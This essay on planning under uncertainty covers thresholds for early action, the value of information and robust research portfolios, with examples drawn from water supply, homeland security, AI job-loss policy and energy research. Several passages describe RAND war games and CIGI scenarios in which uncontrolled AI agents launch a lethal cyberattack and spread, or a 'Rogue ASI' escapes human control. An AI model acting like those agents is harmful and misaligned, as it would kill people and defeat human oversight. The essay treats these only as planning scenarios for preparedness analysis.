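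The avoidable loss can be much smaller than the total loss. If a flood would wreck the water company's works whatever the manager builds, flood walls aren't worth buying, however many scenarios include the flood. The manager also has to compare the lead time of each measure with the warning available. A desalination plant might take five years to build, while a falling river gives a few weeks' warning of a shortage, so a manager who waits for the river to fall would face the shortage without the plant. Tankers can arrive within days, so the manager can safely wait much longer before ordering them.

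### Acting now or waiting for a sign

Suppose the manager can sign two-year contracts with tanker companies, and rehearse using the tankers, for £10,000. If the river works fall short of demand in those two years, this preparation would avoid £400,000 of losses. If she waits for a sign, such as a low river in June, she would pay the same £10,000 then. But other customers may already have hired the nearest tankers, so she would avoid only 70% of those losses.

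Write *p* for the chance of a shortage, *c* for the cost of preparing, *V* for the loss that early action avoids, and *k* for the share of *V* that late action avoids. On average, acting now is worth

*pV* − *c*,

because she pays whether or not the shortage comes. Waiting is worth

*p*(*kV* − *c*),

because she pays only if the sign appears. Acting now is better when *pV* − *c* > *p*(*kV* − *c*), which rearranges to

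*p* > *c* / ((1 − *k*)*V* + *c*).

With *c* = 10 and *V* = 400 (both in thousands of pounds) and *k* = 0.7, the threshold is 10/(120 + 10), or about 7.7%. She should sign now if she thinks the chance of a shortage within two years is higher than that, and otherwise wait.

A shortage can therefore justify preparing even if it is quite unlikely. The contracts would pay for themselves on average at any chance of a shortage above 10/400, or 2.5%, but between 2.5% and 7.7% it is better to wait than to buy them now. A planner who only compares costs with benefits would miss the case for waiting.

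The threshold depends heavily on how well a late response works:

| Share of the loss that late action avoids (*k*) | Act now if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 70% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 100% | Never, because waiting is at least as good |

The formula assumes that the sign appears before every shortage and at no other time, and that responding late costs no more than responding early. Both assumptions make waiting look better than it usually is. If no sign appears before one shortage in five, the threshold falls to 5.4%. If the sign is reliable but tankers cost three times as much in a drought, it falls to 6.7%. The formula also treats losing £400,000 as forty times as bad as losing £10,000, so a company that the larger loss would bankrupt should act at a lower threshold. If a late response would cost more than it saves, the manager should compare acting now with doing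 nothing, which returns the threshold to 2.5%.

The probability has to cover the same period as the preparation. If the chance of a chemical leak is 30% over twenty years and the risk is the same every year, the chance over two years is only about 3.5%. A board that compared the 30% with the threshold for a two-year contract would buy too early.

The causes of a recurring contingency may give different amounts of warning, which affects the value of waiting. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 6%. If drought is the only possible cause, and late tankers would avoid 90% of the loss, waiting is worth £21,000 on average and acting now is worth £14,000. But if half of the 6% comes from chemical spills, which give no useful warning, waiting is worth only £10,500, while acting now is still worth £14,000. A row of ticks in a table of scenarios doesn't show this difference, so the manager should also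 record the expected warning in each cell.

### People who disagree about the odds

As with the choice between desalination and storage, the water company's board only needs to agree on whether the chance of a shortage is above or below the threshold. If three members put the chance at 10%, 20% and 40%, all three should vote for the contracts. A threshold can also make shared sources less of a problem. Even if the five scenarios that included a chemical leak were copies, the probability given in them is 46%, far above the 7.7% threshold for a twenty-year preparation.

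If the finance director puts the chance at 5%, the board has a real but narrower disagreement. At 5%, acting now is still right if late tankers would prevent less than about half the loss. The board can learn something about how much they would prevent by telephoning the tanker companies, but it has no similar way to find out the chance of a drought.

The threshold is less helpful when someone claims an enormous possible loss. If *V* were £400 million, the threshold for spending £10,000 would be about 0.008%, and nobody can say whether an unusual event is more or less likely than that. Almost any cheap precaution would pass. The rule also compares preparing now only with preparing later, so a precaution that passes may still be a worse use of £10,000 than something else the company could buy.

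### Four kinds of response

A planner can sort the possible responses by how much they require the organisation to spend before there is any sign:

| Kind of response | Water company's example | Spending before any sign | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret action | Repairing leaks | All of it | In every scenario considered |
| Hedge | Building a desalination plant | All of it | The chance is above the threshold, often because a warning would come too late |
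| Option kept open | Buying land for a reservoir | A small part | The full project may become necessary, and the chance to start it may disappear |
| Response designed in advance | Drafting the tanker contracts but leaving them unsigned | The cost of planning | A dependable sign would leave enough time to act |

Keeping an option open and designing a response in advance both reduce the loss from waiting. Suppose the manager spends £1,000 on drafting the contracts and agreeing with the board when to sign them, and this raises the share of the loss that late action avoids from 70% to 90%. If the chance of a shortage is 10%, signing now is worth £30,000 on average, while drafting and then waiting is worth £34,000. The 7.7% threshold favours signing now only because it leaves out the drafting plan. With that plan included, signing now is best only if the chance is above 18%.

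Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar idea for national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, and keeping as many long-term options as possible. That is a sensible aim, though a government would still have to decide which options are worth paying to keep.

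The manager can set the trigger for a response designed in advance by using past readings of her signpost, the river's level on the first of June. Suppose that in the company's records, a shortage followed in 3% of years when the level was around 1.8 metres, 8% when it was around 1.5 metres, and 20% when it was around 1.2 metres. If waiting any longer would still mean losing 30% of the benefit, the threshold is a 7.7% chance of shortage, so she should set the trigger at about 1.5 metres. With a higher trigger she would hire tankers in too many ordinary summers, and with a lower one she would have to compete for them in a drought.

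The board should approve the spending when it sets the trigger. Otherwise, the manager will have to call a meeting when the river reaches 1.5 metres, and somebody will probably suggest waiting to see whether it rains.

### Fifteen disasters and thirty-six capabilities

Emergency managers often plan for the consequences that different disasters share. For example, an earthquake, a nerve-gas attack and a flu pandemic can all fill hospitals. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security used this approach nationwide.

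Experts drafted fifteen National Planning Scenarios, which covered natural disasters, pandemic influenza and several kinds of terrorism: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive, cyber, and attacks on food and farming. They wanted the smallest set of credible, high-consequence scenarios that would reveal a broad range of needs. Officials also listed what people would have to do before, during and after such events. This Universal Task List had about 1,600 tasks, according to the trade publication Government Technology, and no single organisation had to perform them all.

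The government then defined the capabilities agencies would need for the tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* puts the number of capability areas at 36, or about one for every 44 tasks. A city could compare its hospitals, radios and rescue teams with that list without guessing which disaster would come. The scenarios also guided training, exercises and federal grants, so the choice of scenarios could affect where money went.

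That choice is the weakest part of the system. The experts picked scenarios to reveal needs, not because the events were likely, so the number of scenarios that require a capability is a poor guide to how often anyone will use it. With seven kinds of terrorism on the list, equipment useful only against terrorists could appear in more scenarios than equipment useful only in floods, even for a town that floods every few years.

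"More hospital capacity" can also refer to different needs in different scenarios, as "outside water" did for the water company. An agreement to share beds with a neighbouring state would help after an earthquake, but in a pandemic the neighbour's hospitals may be full too.

A list of 36 capabilities also isn't enough to set a budget. A mayor whose city lacks ten of them still needs to know what each would cost, how much loss it would prevent there, and whether she could get it in time if she waited.

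### Anthropic's plan for job losses

The scenarios for homeland security differ in kind. Scenarios for the effect of AI on jobs differ largely in severity, which makes it natural to prepare in stages. Anthropic (2026) does this for the United States in its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June. It recommends some measures now, in almost any scenario, and others if unemployment rises:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
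|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, but with people changing jobs faster than they can adapt | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers, training grants, better job matching |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for people who have exhausted them, help for the worst-hit industries, rules and incentives to slow displacement |
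| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and more public spending on work such as care; possibly a universal basic income, public funds that own stakes in AI, and new taxes |

For Tier 3, Anthropic names possible taxes and ways of sharing wealth but says that it isn't ready to advocate specific ones.

Modernising the systems that pay unemployment benefits is the best candidate for a no-regret action, and Anthropic treats it as a foundation for all three tiers. Many states still use old computer systems, which struggled with the number of claims in the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions. Faster systems would help in any recession, whatever caused it. They would also make it safer to wait before adopting the Tier 2 measures, because the money would reach people sooner after a decision.

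The investment accounts are harder to justify this way. Anthropic puts them in Tier 1 because they need time to grow, and it accepts that they can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes $1,050 after one year and about $1,630 after ten. This slow growth is a good reason to start early if the accounts are worth having, but it doesn't show they are worth their cost in every scenario. They look more like a hedge against income moving gradually from workers to owners of capital.

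Some of the other measures may not work well in any scenario. One is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic notes that American evidence on it is encouraging, but that studies from Canada and Germany are less so. A government might reasonably try it in a few states before calling it robust.

Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human labour fell permanently, because they could tie income more closely to having a job just when society needed to loosen that link. Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff are the clearest examples, because both direct money to people who have jobs. In a short recession, that helps workers stay employed until demand recovers. In a permanent restructuring, a government could end up paying firms to preserve jobs that will never be viable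 again, leaving less money for people with no prospect of work.

These measures therefore aren't no-regret actions if permanent restructuring is one of the scenarios. They might still be worth adopting, but they need a trigger for ending as well as for starting. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the tools from Tiers 1 and 2 if conditions approach Tier 3. That will be politically difficult because the people and firms receiving the money will want to keep it. It would therefore be better to write an end date or a limit into the original law.

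Anthropic has an interest in these choices because it sells technology that may cause the job losses. Under its plan, support for rules that slow displacement begins at around 10% unemployment, and taxes on AI use appear only among the possibilities for Tier 3. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), an earlier collection of policy ideas, listed taxes on computing power or AI output under moderate scenarios. It listed faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would directly benefit Anthropic, under nearly all scenarios. The collection included other people's proposals and didn't necessarily represent the company's positions, so the plan's treatment of taxes isn't clearly a reversal. Self-interest doesn't explain the whole plan, since rules to slow displacement would probably reduce Anthropic's sales, but a government should still choose its own thresholds.

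### Whether unemployment would give enough warning

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. However, the company's own modelling suggests that it would miss important changes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published three months after the policy plan, describes three scenarios for the American economy in 2030:

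| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of national income (about 60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | Within the historical range | Within the historical range | Above typical recession levels |

In the substantial scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, and wages would be essentially flat for knowledge workers, who make up about 62% of workers in the model. Unemployment would still be too ordinary to trigger anything beyond Tier 1. That may be acceptable, since the economy would be larger and workers as a group would earn slightly more than without AI. But if a government wants to respond to stagnant pay, it needs a trigger that depends on pay. Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force and workers' share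 of national income, but it doesn't set a threshold for any of them that would trigger a response.

The model may also understate how much unemployment could rise, because it leaves out business cycles, financial crises and any fall in total spending when people lose their jobs.

Unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. It reached 10% in the United States in 2009, after the financial crisis, and went higher in 2020, during the pandemic. The cause hardly matters for unemployment benefits, because people need the money regardless of why they lost their jobs. But rules that slow the adoption of AI would do little to end a banking crisis and might delay the recovery, so they need a second condition, such as evidence that job losses are concentrated in work that AI has taken over.

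Timing is a problem even when the cause is clear. Suppose unemployment is rising by half a percentage point a month and a state needs four months to start paying extra benefits. For the first payments to arrive when unemployment reaches 10%, the state has to begin at 8%. The United States already has an automatic scheme, the Extended Benefits programme of 1970, which lengthens unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic says that the programme's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions too. It therefore suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

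Tier 3 doesn't yet have a usable trigger, because "historical peaks" could mean the roughly 15% unemployment of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of the Great Depression. A government that didn't choose between them in advance would have to argue about which one applies with unemployment already at 16%.

One alternative is to measure displacement more directly. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 tabletop games about economic disruption from AI. It recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising in advance emergency spending that starts when displacement crosses set thresholds. Measuring displacement would separate AI from other causes of unemployment better than a single national figure does. But someone would have to decide whether a worker lost her job to AI, to a competitor that used AI, or for another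 reason that her employer blamed on AI. Until statisticians can do that reliably, a combination of unemployment, wages and hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI is probably more practical.

Triggers do have one political advantage, which is that people who expect different scenarios could support the same law. When Anthropic surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, the typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, while about 10% of people's answers implied the extreme one. People who don't expect mass unemployment could support the law because they would expect its most expensive provisions never to take effect.

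### RAND's crisis exercises

The economic games belong to a series called Infinite Potential, in which RAND tests how people would respond to crises involving advanced AI. Rich Girven of RAND says the series included 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, and that it aims to prepare for crises, not predict them. In each two-hour exercise, players often act as the president's national security advisers. They discuss a crisis, receive news that usually makes it worse, and discuss it again.

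In one scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this scenario with 50 players in total, about two-thirds of them analysts and the rest current or former government officials.

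The players' preferred responses depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in shutting down networks. The United States could hardly do both. The players therefore looked for responses that made sense whoever was responsible, and called these "no-regret":

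- Strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems.
- Isolate data centres that the attack may have compromised.
- Plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

The players used "no-regret" loosely, since they compared several possible attackers within a single scenario and didn't estimate whether the benefits would exceed the costs. Planning how to disable robots probably still qualifies because it costs little. Isolating a data centre is riskier, because hospitals and banks may depend on it, and a mistaken shutdown could do more damage than the attack. The players asked for better estimates of the social and economic effects of emergency measures. It would be better to design isolation in advance as a possible response, with a list of what each data centre supports and a rule for who can order the shutdown.

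Other exercises in the series provide a better test of what recurs across scenarios:

- RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI. Players struggled to work out quickly enough who was behind the unrest, and RAND recommends faster attribution and better government knowledge of advanced AI.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe ten exercises about a pandemic from an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.
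- Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs in which China starts a crash programme to build AGI and an American company claims to have built it already. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself.

In all of these, players wanted to find out faster what was happening. That need is too general to fund, because a laboratory that detects new viruses can't trace a cyberattack. A team of government experts who can examine AI systems is more specific. Such a team would help with the rogue agents and the company's claim to have built AGI, and RAND recommends a similar capacity after the economic games. The team would do much less to detect a virus already spreading between people.

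This agreement is some evidence, because the crises are quite different and the players varied. But the format encourages it. The designers give players a sudden crisis and incomplete information, and note-takers record which capabilities the players wish they had, so we should expect players to ask for better information. Many of the exercises also share designers. And because the exercises are all about crises, they can't show how useful the experts would be if AI caused only slow, ordinary problems.

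RAND has started to compare the scenarios formally in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which combines observations from 26 games. Smith and colleagues also propose a step that could be more informative. They may rerun the cyberattack scenario with players who can already trace the attack quickly. If those players choose better responses, the government has a stronger case for funding that ability. If they argue just as long and choose much the same responses, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

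## Choosing research to fund

If RAND's players did make better decisions when they could trace an attack quickly, the government would still need tools to trace attacks. Some of those tools may not exist yet, in which case the government would have to pay for research without knowing what it would produce.

A planner with several scenarios might fund a research project for any of three reasons:

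- It would improve a response that many scenarios require. The water company should repair leaks in all four of its scenarios, so a better way of finding leaks would help in all four.
- It would help to tell the scenarios apart. A study of how the river responds to warming could show whether Dry decades is likely.
- It would create a response that doesn't exist yet, such as a treatment that lets the works stay open after a chemical spill.

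One project can do more than one of these things. But improving a response can make it less useful to tell scenarios apart, because the better one action works across all the scenarios, the less it matters which of them is coming.

### What knowing the scenario would be worth

In the manager's payoff table for storage (A), desalination (B) and the pipeline (C), desalination has the highest average benefit, £5.67 million, if Boom town, Spill and Dry decades are equally likely. If a perfect study could tell her which scenario was coming before she chose, she would build the pipeline for a boom (£9 million), storage for a spill (£5 million) and the desalination plant for a drought (£12 million). She doesn't know in advance what the study will find, so she should expect the average of these three benefits, £8.67 million. She should therefore pay no more for the study than the difference, 8.67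 − 5.67 = £3.00 million.

In general, if *p*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s*, the *expected value of perfect information* is

Σ *p*(*s*) best(*s*) − max over *a* of Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*),

where both sums run over the scenarios.

If people can't agree on the probabilities, the value of learning the scenario is a range instead of a single figure. Regret is what she loses by not knowing the scenario, so for any set of probabilities, the value equals the lowest expected regret among the three actions.

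| Chance of Boom town, Spill, Dry decades | Best choice without the study | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Pipeline | £0 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | Desalination | £0.9 million |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | Storage | £2.0 million |
| A third each | Desalination | £3.0 million |
| 58%, 0%, 42% | Storage or desalination | £4.7 million |

The last row is the maximum. If a consultant asked for £5 million to find out which scenario was coming, the manager could refuse without discussing the chance of a drought. At £2 million, she would need at least a rough view of the probabilities.

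Real studies are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a climate study can only predict whether Dry decades will happen, and is right 80% of the time. With equal weights, the manager would build the desalination plant if the study predicted drought and the pipeline if it didn't. Her expected benefit would be £7.00 million, so the study is worth £1.33 million. If the study is right only 60% of the time, its value falls to about £270,000. It is worth nothing if she gets the results after signing the building contract.

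The perfect study has value only because different scenarios favour different actions. Suppose researchers develop a tank lining that adds £2 million to the benefit of storage in every scenario. Storage then becomes the best choice on average, at £7.33 million, and the value of perfect information drops from £3 million to £2 million. If the lining added £7 million, storage would be at least as good as the alternatives in every scenario, so knowing which scenario was coming would be worth nothing for this decision.

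Research on the action itself could still be valuable. It might make storage cheaper, or show that storage works less well than the engineers think, which would matter in every scenario. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes both kinds of research. It commits $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of promising economic policies. If a trial showed that wage insurance doesn't work, a government could drop it without knowing how high unemployment would go. Anthropic also wants government statisticians to track job losses from AI more closely, and says this will be valuable whatever happens. That is probably right, but only because so much else in its plan depends on the level of unemployment.

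### The core index

A funder usually has to choose a portfolio of projects, and its advisers may disagree about what each project is worth. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, developed a method called robust portfolio modelling that doesn't require the funder to settle the disagreement first. The funder states the range of assumptions it is willing to consider, for example that a project scores between 50 and 60, or that one scenario is more likely than another. It then discards any portfolio that is *dominated*, meaning that another affordable portfolio is at least as good under all of those assumptions and better under at least one.

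A project's *core index* is the share of the remaining portfolios that include it. The funder should support projects with an index of 100%, called core projects, and reject those with an index of 0%. Projects in between are borderline.

Suppose the water company can afford two of four equally expensive research projects. Its two hydrologists disagree about their benefits, in hundreds of thousands of pounds:

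| Project | First hydrologist | Second hydrologist |
|---|---|---|
| Leak sensors | 6 | 5 |
| Better filters | 4 | 2 |
| Cheaper wells | 1 | 4 |
| Cloud seeding | 1 | 1 |

There are six possible pairs:

| Pair | First hydrologist | Second hydrologist | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and filters | 10 | 7 | No |
| Sensors and wells | 7 | 9 | No |
| Sensors and cloud seeding | 7 | 6 | Yes |
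| Filters and wells | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Filters and cloud seeding | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Wells and cloud seeding | 2 | 5 | Yes |

Sensors are in both of the remaining pairs, so the company should fund them. It should reject cloud seeding, which is in neither. Wells and filters each have a core index of 50%, so the company needs more information about them. Suppose the first hydrologist values wells at 4 after seeing the results of a test borehole. The pair of sensors and wells then scores 10 and 9, and dominates every other pair.

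Liesiö (2008), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, explains why the funder should focus on narrowing its estimates for borderline projects. Doing so for a core or rejected project doesn't eliminate any of the remaining portfolios, so it can't settle the other choices. In the example, finding out whether sensors are worth 5 or 6 would waste money.

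The advice to fund a core project whatever we learn holds only if new information narrows the range of assumptions we started with. Suppose a third adviser joins, who thinks the sensors won't work and values the four projects, in the order of the first table, at 0, 3, 3 and 1. The pair of filters and wells is no longer dominated, because it is the best pair in his view. Sensors, filters and wells now all have a core index of 67%, and the company has no core project.

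The borehole's usefulness also depends on the budget. If the company could afford three projects, it would fund sensors, filters and wells whichever hydrologist was right, so the borehole wouldn't help it decide what to fund.

The method can also produce too few firm recommendations because it gives weight to cases where many estimates are wrong at once. *Adjustable robustness for multi-attribute project portfolio selection* (Fliedner and Liesiö, 2016) limits how many project scores can differ from their most likely values at the same time. This makes the results more decisive, but someone has to choose the limit.

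### Energy research where the experts disagree

In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) used a related method to study government research on five low-carbon technologies. Teams at the University of Massachusetts, Harvard and FEEM, an Italian research institute, had each asked experts how far research would improve the technologies and cut their costs. Baker and colleagues combined the experts' answers within each team but kept the three teams' forecasts separate because they differed.

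Each of the five technologies could receive a low, middle or high research budget, which makes 3⁵ = 243 portfolios. The researchers used a model of the world's energy system and economy to estimate the cost of limiting warming to about 2°C with each portfolio. They added the portfolio's research spending to this cost, multiplying the spending by four because theory suggests that research costs society more than the sum spent on it.

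Only 13 of the 243 portfolios were not dominated. Counting the budgets in those 13 gives:

| Technology | Low budget | Middle budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from plant matter | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Nuclear fission | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Carbon capture and storage | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Solar | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Liquid biofuels | 3 | 6 | 4 |

A high research budget for electricity from plant matter is a core choice, and nuclear power should receive at least the middle budget. Baker and colleagues found the most disagreement over solar and biofuels, and suggested studying those two further.

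Nuclear power also shows that the core index doesn't measure how likely a choice is to be best. The high nuclear budget is in slightly more of the 13 portfolios than the middle budget. But when the researchers tried about 5,150 ways of weighting the three teams, the best portfolio had the middle budget 98% of the time.

We can also use their cost figures to estimate the value of information. If the three teams are equally likely to be right, the best portfolio has an expected cost of about $20.5 trillion. Knowing which team was right before choosing would reduce the average to about $19.7 trillion, a saving of roughly $750 billion. The most expensive of the 243 portfolios costs $417 million a year. No study could completely settle which team is right, but one that reduced the uncertainty even slightly would probably be worth its cost.

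Some disagreements between forecasts aren't worth resolving because the answer wouldn't change the decision. The Harvard and FEEM forecasts, for example, favour the same portfolio, whichever team is right. It would be more useful to study whether the Massachusetts team is right, because its forecasts favour much less spending on solar and carbon capture than the other two teams' forecasts do.

The 13 out of 13 result for electricity from plant matter is less secure than it looks. The Harvard forecasts didn't separate this electricity from liquid biofuels, so Baker and colleagues assumed that the research money was split evenly between the two. They also used only one economic model and one climate target. A later study, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff's *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, used several models and several sets of experts, and found less disagreement under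 stricter climate policies. A government that has already committed to a strict target may therefore find it easier to agree on which research to fund.

### Research that takes decades

Some research takes far longer to produce results than a desalination plant takes to build. *Agricultural research spending must increase in light of future uncertainties* (2017), by Cai, Golub and Hertel, deals with farm research, which can take decades to raise harvests. Increasing research budgets in 2050 would be too late to solve a food shortage that year.

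The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five standard scenarios for the century. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes them as covering wide ranges of population, income and temperature. Cai, Golub and Hertel worked out the best course of research spending for each pathway, then used minimax regret to choose a single spending plan. They concluded that spending must increase.

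The long delay is a strong reason to act early. How much to spend is less certain, because a minimax answer may depend largely on one or two extreme pathways. A government that thought those pathways very unlikely could reasonably spend less.

### Vaccines for viruses nobody has seen

Vaccine researchers have the same problem with delay, and they don't know which virus they will need to stop. Viruses from about two dozen families infect people. In the *prototype pathogen* approach, researchers choose one or a few viruses from a family, work out which part of each a vaccine should target, and test a candidate vaccine. If a related virus starts a pandemic, they can adapt the design instead of starting from nothing. Other researchers work on *platforms*, such as messenger RNA, which let manufacturers make vaccines against different viruses in much the same way.

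Covid-19 is the best example so far. Researchers studying MERS, a related virus identified in 2012, had found how to hold the spike protein in the shape a vaccine should target. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health used this design for their Covid vaccine. They gave the first trial dose on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

Prototype research creates a response that may never be used. If the next pandemic comes from one of 24 virus families, the work specific to the other 23 won't help. A funder can still justify this work if each programme is cheap compared with the losses from a pandemic. Platform research improves a response needed in many scenarios, since the same factories could make vaccines against several families. Surveillance of animal viruses helps to tell the scenarios apart and could show which families to study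 first. The order would matter less if a platform made it quick and cheap to prepare for every family.

The first countries to approve a fully tested Covid vaccine did so in December 2020, after trials and manufacturing had taken up most of the year. More money for prototype vaccines would have done little to shorten those stages. A prototype also doesn't guarantee a working vaccine. Researchers have worked on HIV vaccines since the 1980s, and none has been licensed.

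### Crowding and tractability

Even if research is useful in every scenario, one more grant may achieve very little. Suppose each research team has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem. The first team raises the chance of a solution from zero to 10%. With 20 teams working on it, the chance is 88%, and another team adds about one percentage point.

Research teams' chances of success are rarely independent. If 20 teams all use the same method and it can't work, a team with a different method may add much more than any of them. CFG makes this argument for its proposed "CERN for AI", because it thinks the leading AI companies follow closely correlated research strategies. A public laboratory could study the approaches they neglect.

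Funders should also distinguish *tractability*, the chance that extra work will make progress, from how easily they can spend the money. CFG rates its proposal to fund foundational AI safety science as politically easy and not very difficult to implement. Those ratings apply to setting up a funding programme, which a government could do within a year without solving any of the scientific problems.

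### AI safety research

AI safety research was among both CFG's policies for Europe and the joint recommendations of the two rival camps. But the label covers several kinds of research, which are useful for different reasons:

| Research | Reason to fund it | Where it would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that survive tampering with an openly available model | Create a response | Plateau, with capable open models everywhere |
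| Alignment of systems more capable than people | Create a response | Takeoff |
| Controls that limit the harm a misaligned system can do | Improve a response | Any scenario in which AI systems act on their own |
| Measurements that show which future is coming | Tell scenarios apart | Before the futures diverge |

Support for the whole category is therefore like the finding that the water company needs "outside water" in every scenario. That support is a good reason to have a programme, but the funder still has to choose projects. Two people, one expecting Plateau and the other Takeoff, could both vote for the programme but disagree about nearly every grant.

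The joint essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is more specific about which research both camps support. It lists research on how AI systems generalise from their training, how to read a model's inner workings and its written reasoning, and how to supervise systems on tasks that people find hard to check. These are probably the closest thing to core projects in this field, although nobody has compared them with the alternatives in a formal portfolio.

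Both camps also want measurements that would show which of their two futures is coming. The results could change how much money goes to alignment, because the camps disagree about how much depends on solving it. But these measurements will be hard to find, because a test can't help anyone choose between the camps if both expect the same result. Three of the essay's authors spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

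Research may also finish too late to be useful. When the essay appeared in November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. An eight-year alignment programme that began in 2026 would finish in 2034, after two of those dates. Alignment research may be most valuable in the fast scenarios, which also leave the least time for it. This is a reason to start soon and to fund some work that could produce usable results within two or three years.

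The evidence on current funding is thin. CFG says that only 2% of AI research focuses on safety, and that, by contrast, about 90% of the drug industry's research and development spending goes on safety testing and quality assurance. The 2% figure suggests that the field is small compared with the rest of AI research, but it isn't a spending total and doesn't show which projects lack money. The comparison with drugs is also loose, because clinical trials test finished products, usually for effectiveness as well as safety, while CFG's proposal is mainly for basic science. It would be more useful to know which good safety projects went unfunded last year and what they would have cost.

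Some problems in the field are much more tractable than others. CFG calls training methods that resist tampering technically unproven, and accepts that it may be impossible to prevent all misuse of a model that anyone can download. Research that reliably showed this was impossible could still be worth funding, because governments would then know that they had to choose between restricting open models and preparing for their misuse. If the results were ambiguous, governments might keep waiting for a technical solution.

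There is a good case for public funding of AI safety research now, because people with very different expectations support it and much of it can't be done in a hurry. There is much less evidence about how large the budget should be.

### Research that helps in one scenario and harms in another

One point CFG makes in favour of safety research is that it often brings competitive advantages. Those advantages would be welcome in Plateau, but in Arms Race, a method that made AI systems more reliable could also make them more useful to the armed forces, and so encourage both sides to deploy them sooner. CFG rates safety research as "critical" in Arms Race without discussing this possibility.

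Suppose a project would bring a benefit of 10 in every scenario except one, where it would cause a loss of 40. It is worth funding on average only if the chance of the harmful scenario is below 20%. In robust portfolio modelling, the project can't be a core project if the probabilities the funder considers for the harmful scenario include 100%, because the best portfolio at that probability leaves the project out.

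The research may also change which scenario happens. If companies believed that new safeguards made open models safe, they might release more powerful ones, and misuse would become more likely if the safeguards then failed. *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues, 2017) accounts for effects like this by letting the probabilities of the scenarios depend on the actions chosen. The funder still has to estimate the size of the effect, which may be harder than estimating the direct benefits.

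Vaccine research has similar risks. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was very similar to strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Researchers can study how to target a family of viruses without making any of them more transmissible, so a funder could pay for that work and refuse to fund experiments that increase transmissibility. Where the useful and harmful parts can't be separated as easily, it could pay for a small first stage and require an outside review before the next, giving the reviewers the power to keep dangerous details unpublished. The review should come before the dangerous experiment, since stopping the grant afterwards wouldn't undo an accident or a leak.

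## What agreement across scenarios leaves out

Suppose a government can afford only one of two preparations. The first would save 10 people in each of five scenarios, and the second would save 1,000 people in only one of them. A planner who counts the scenarios in which each preparation helps would prefer the first by five to one. But if the single scenario has a 10% chance of happening, the second preparation saves 100 people on average, ten times as many as the first. The second is the better choice whenever that chance is above 1%.

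### When one scenario outweighs the rest

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) starts from how bad a scenario would be rather than what it shares with others. The report followed a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part.

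The five scenarios are drawn from 30 combinations of five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three options for the number of leading developers. The selection deliberately favours extreme scenarios, because those are harder to handle and people tend to neglect them. In AI Stall, progress nearly stops. In Precarious Precipice, AI is powerful but still short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. People control several such systems in Hypercompetition, one in Hyperpower and none in Rogue ASI.

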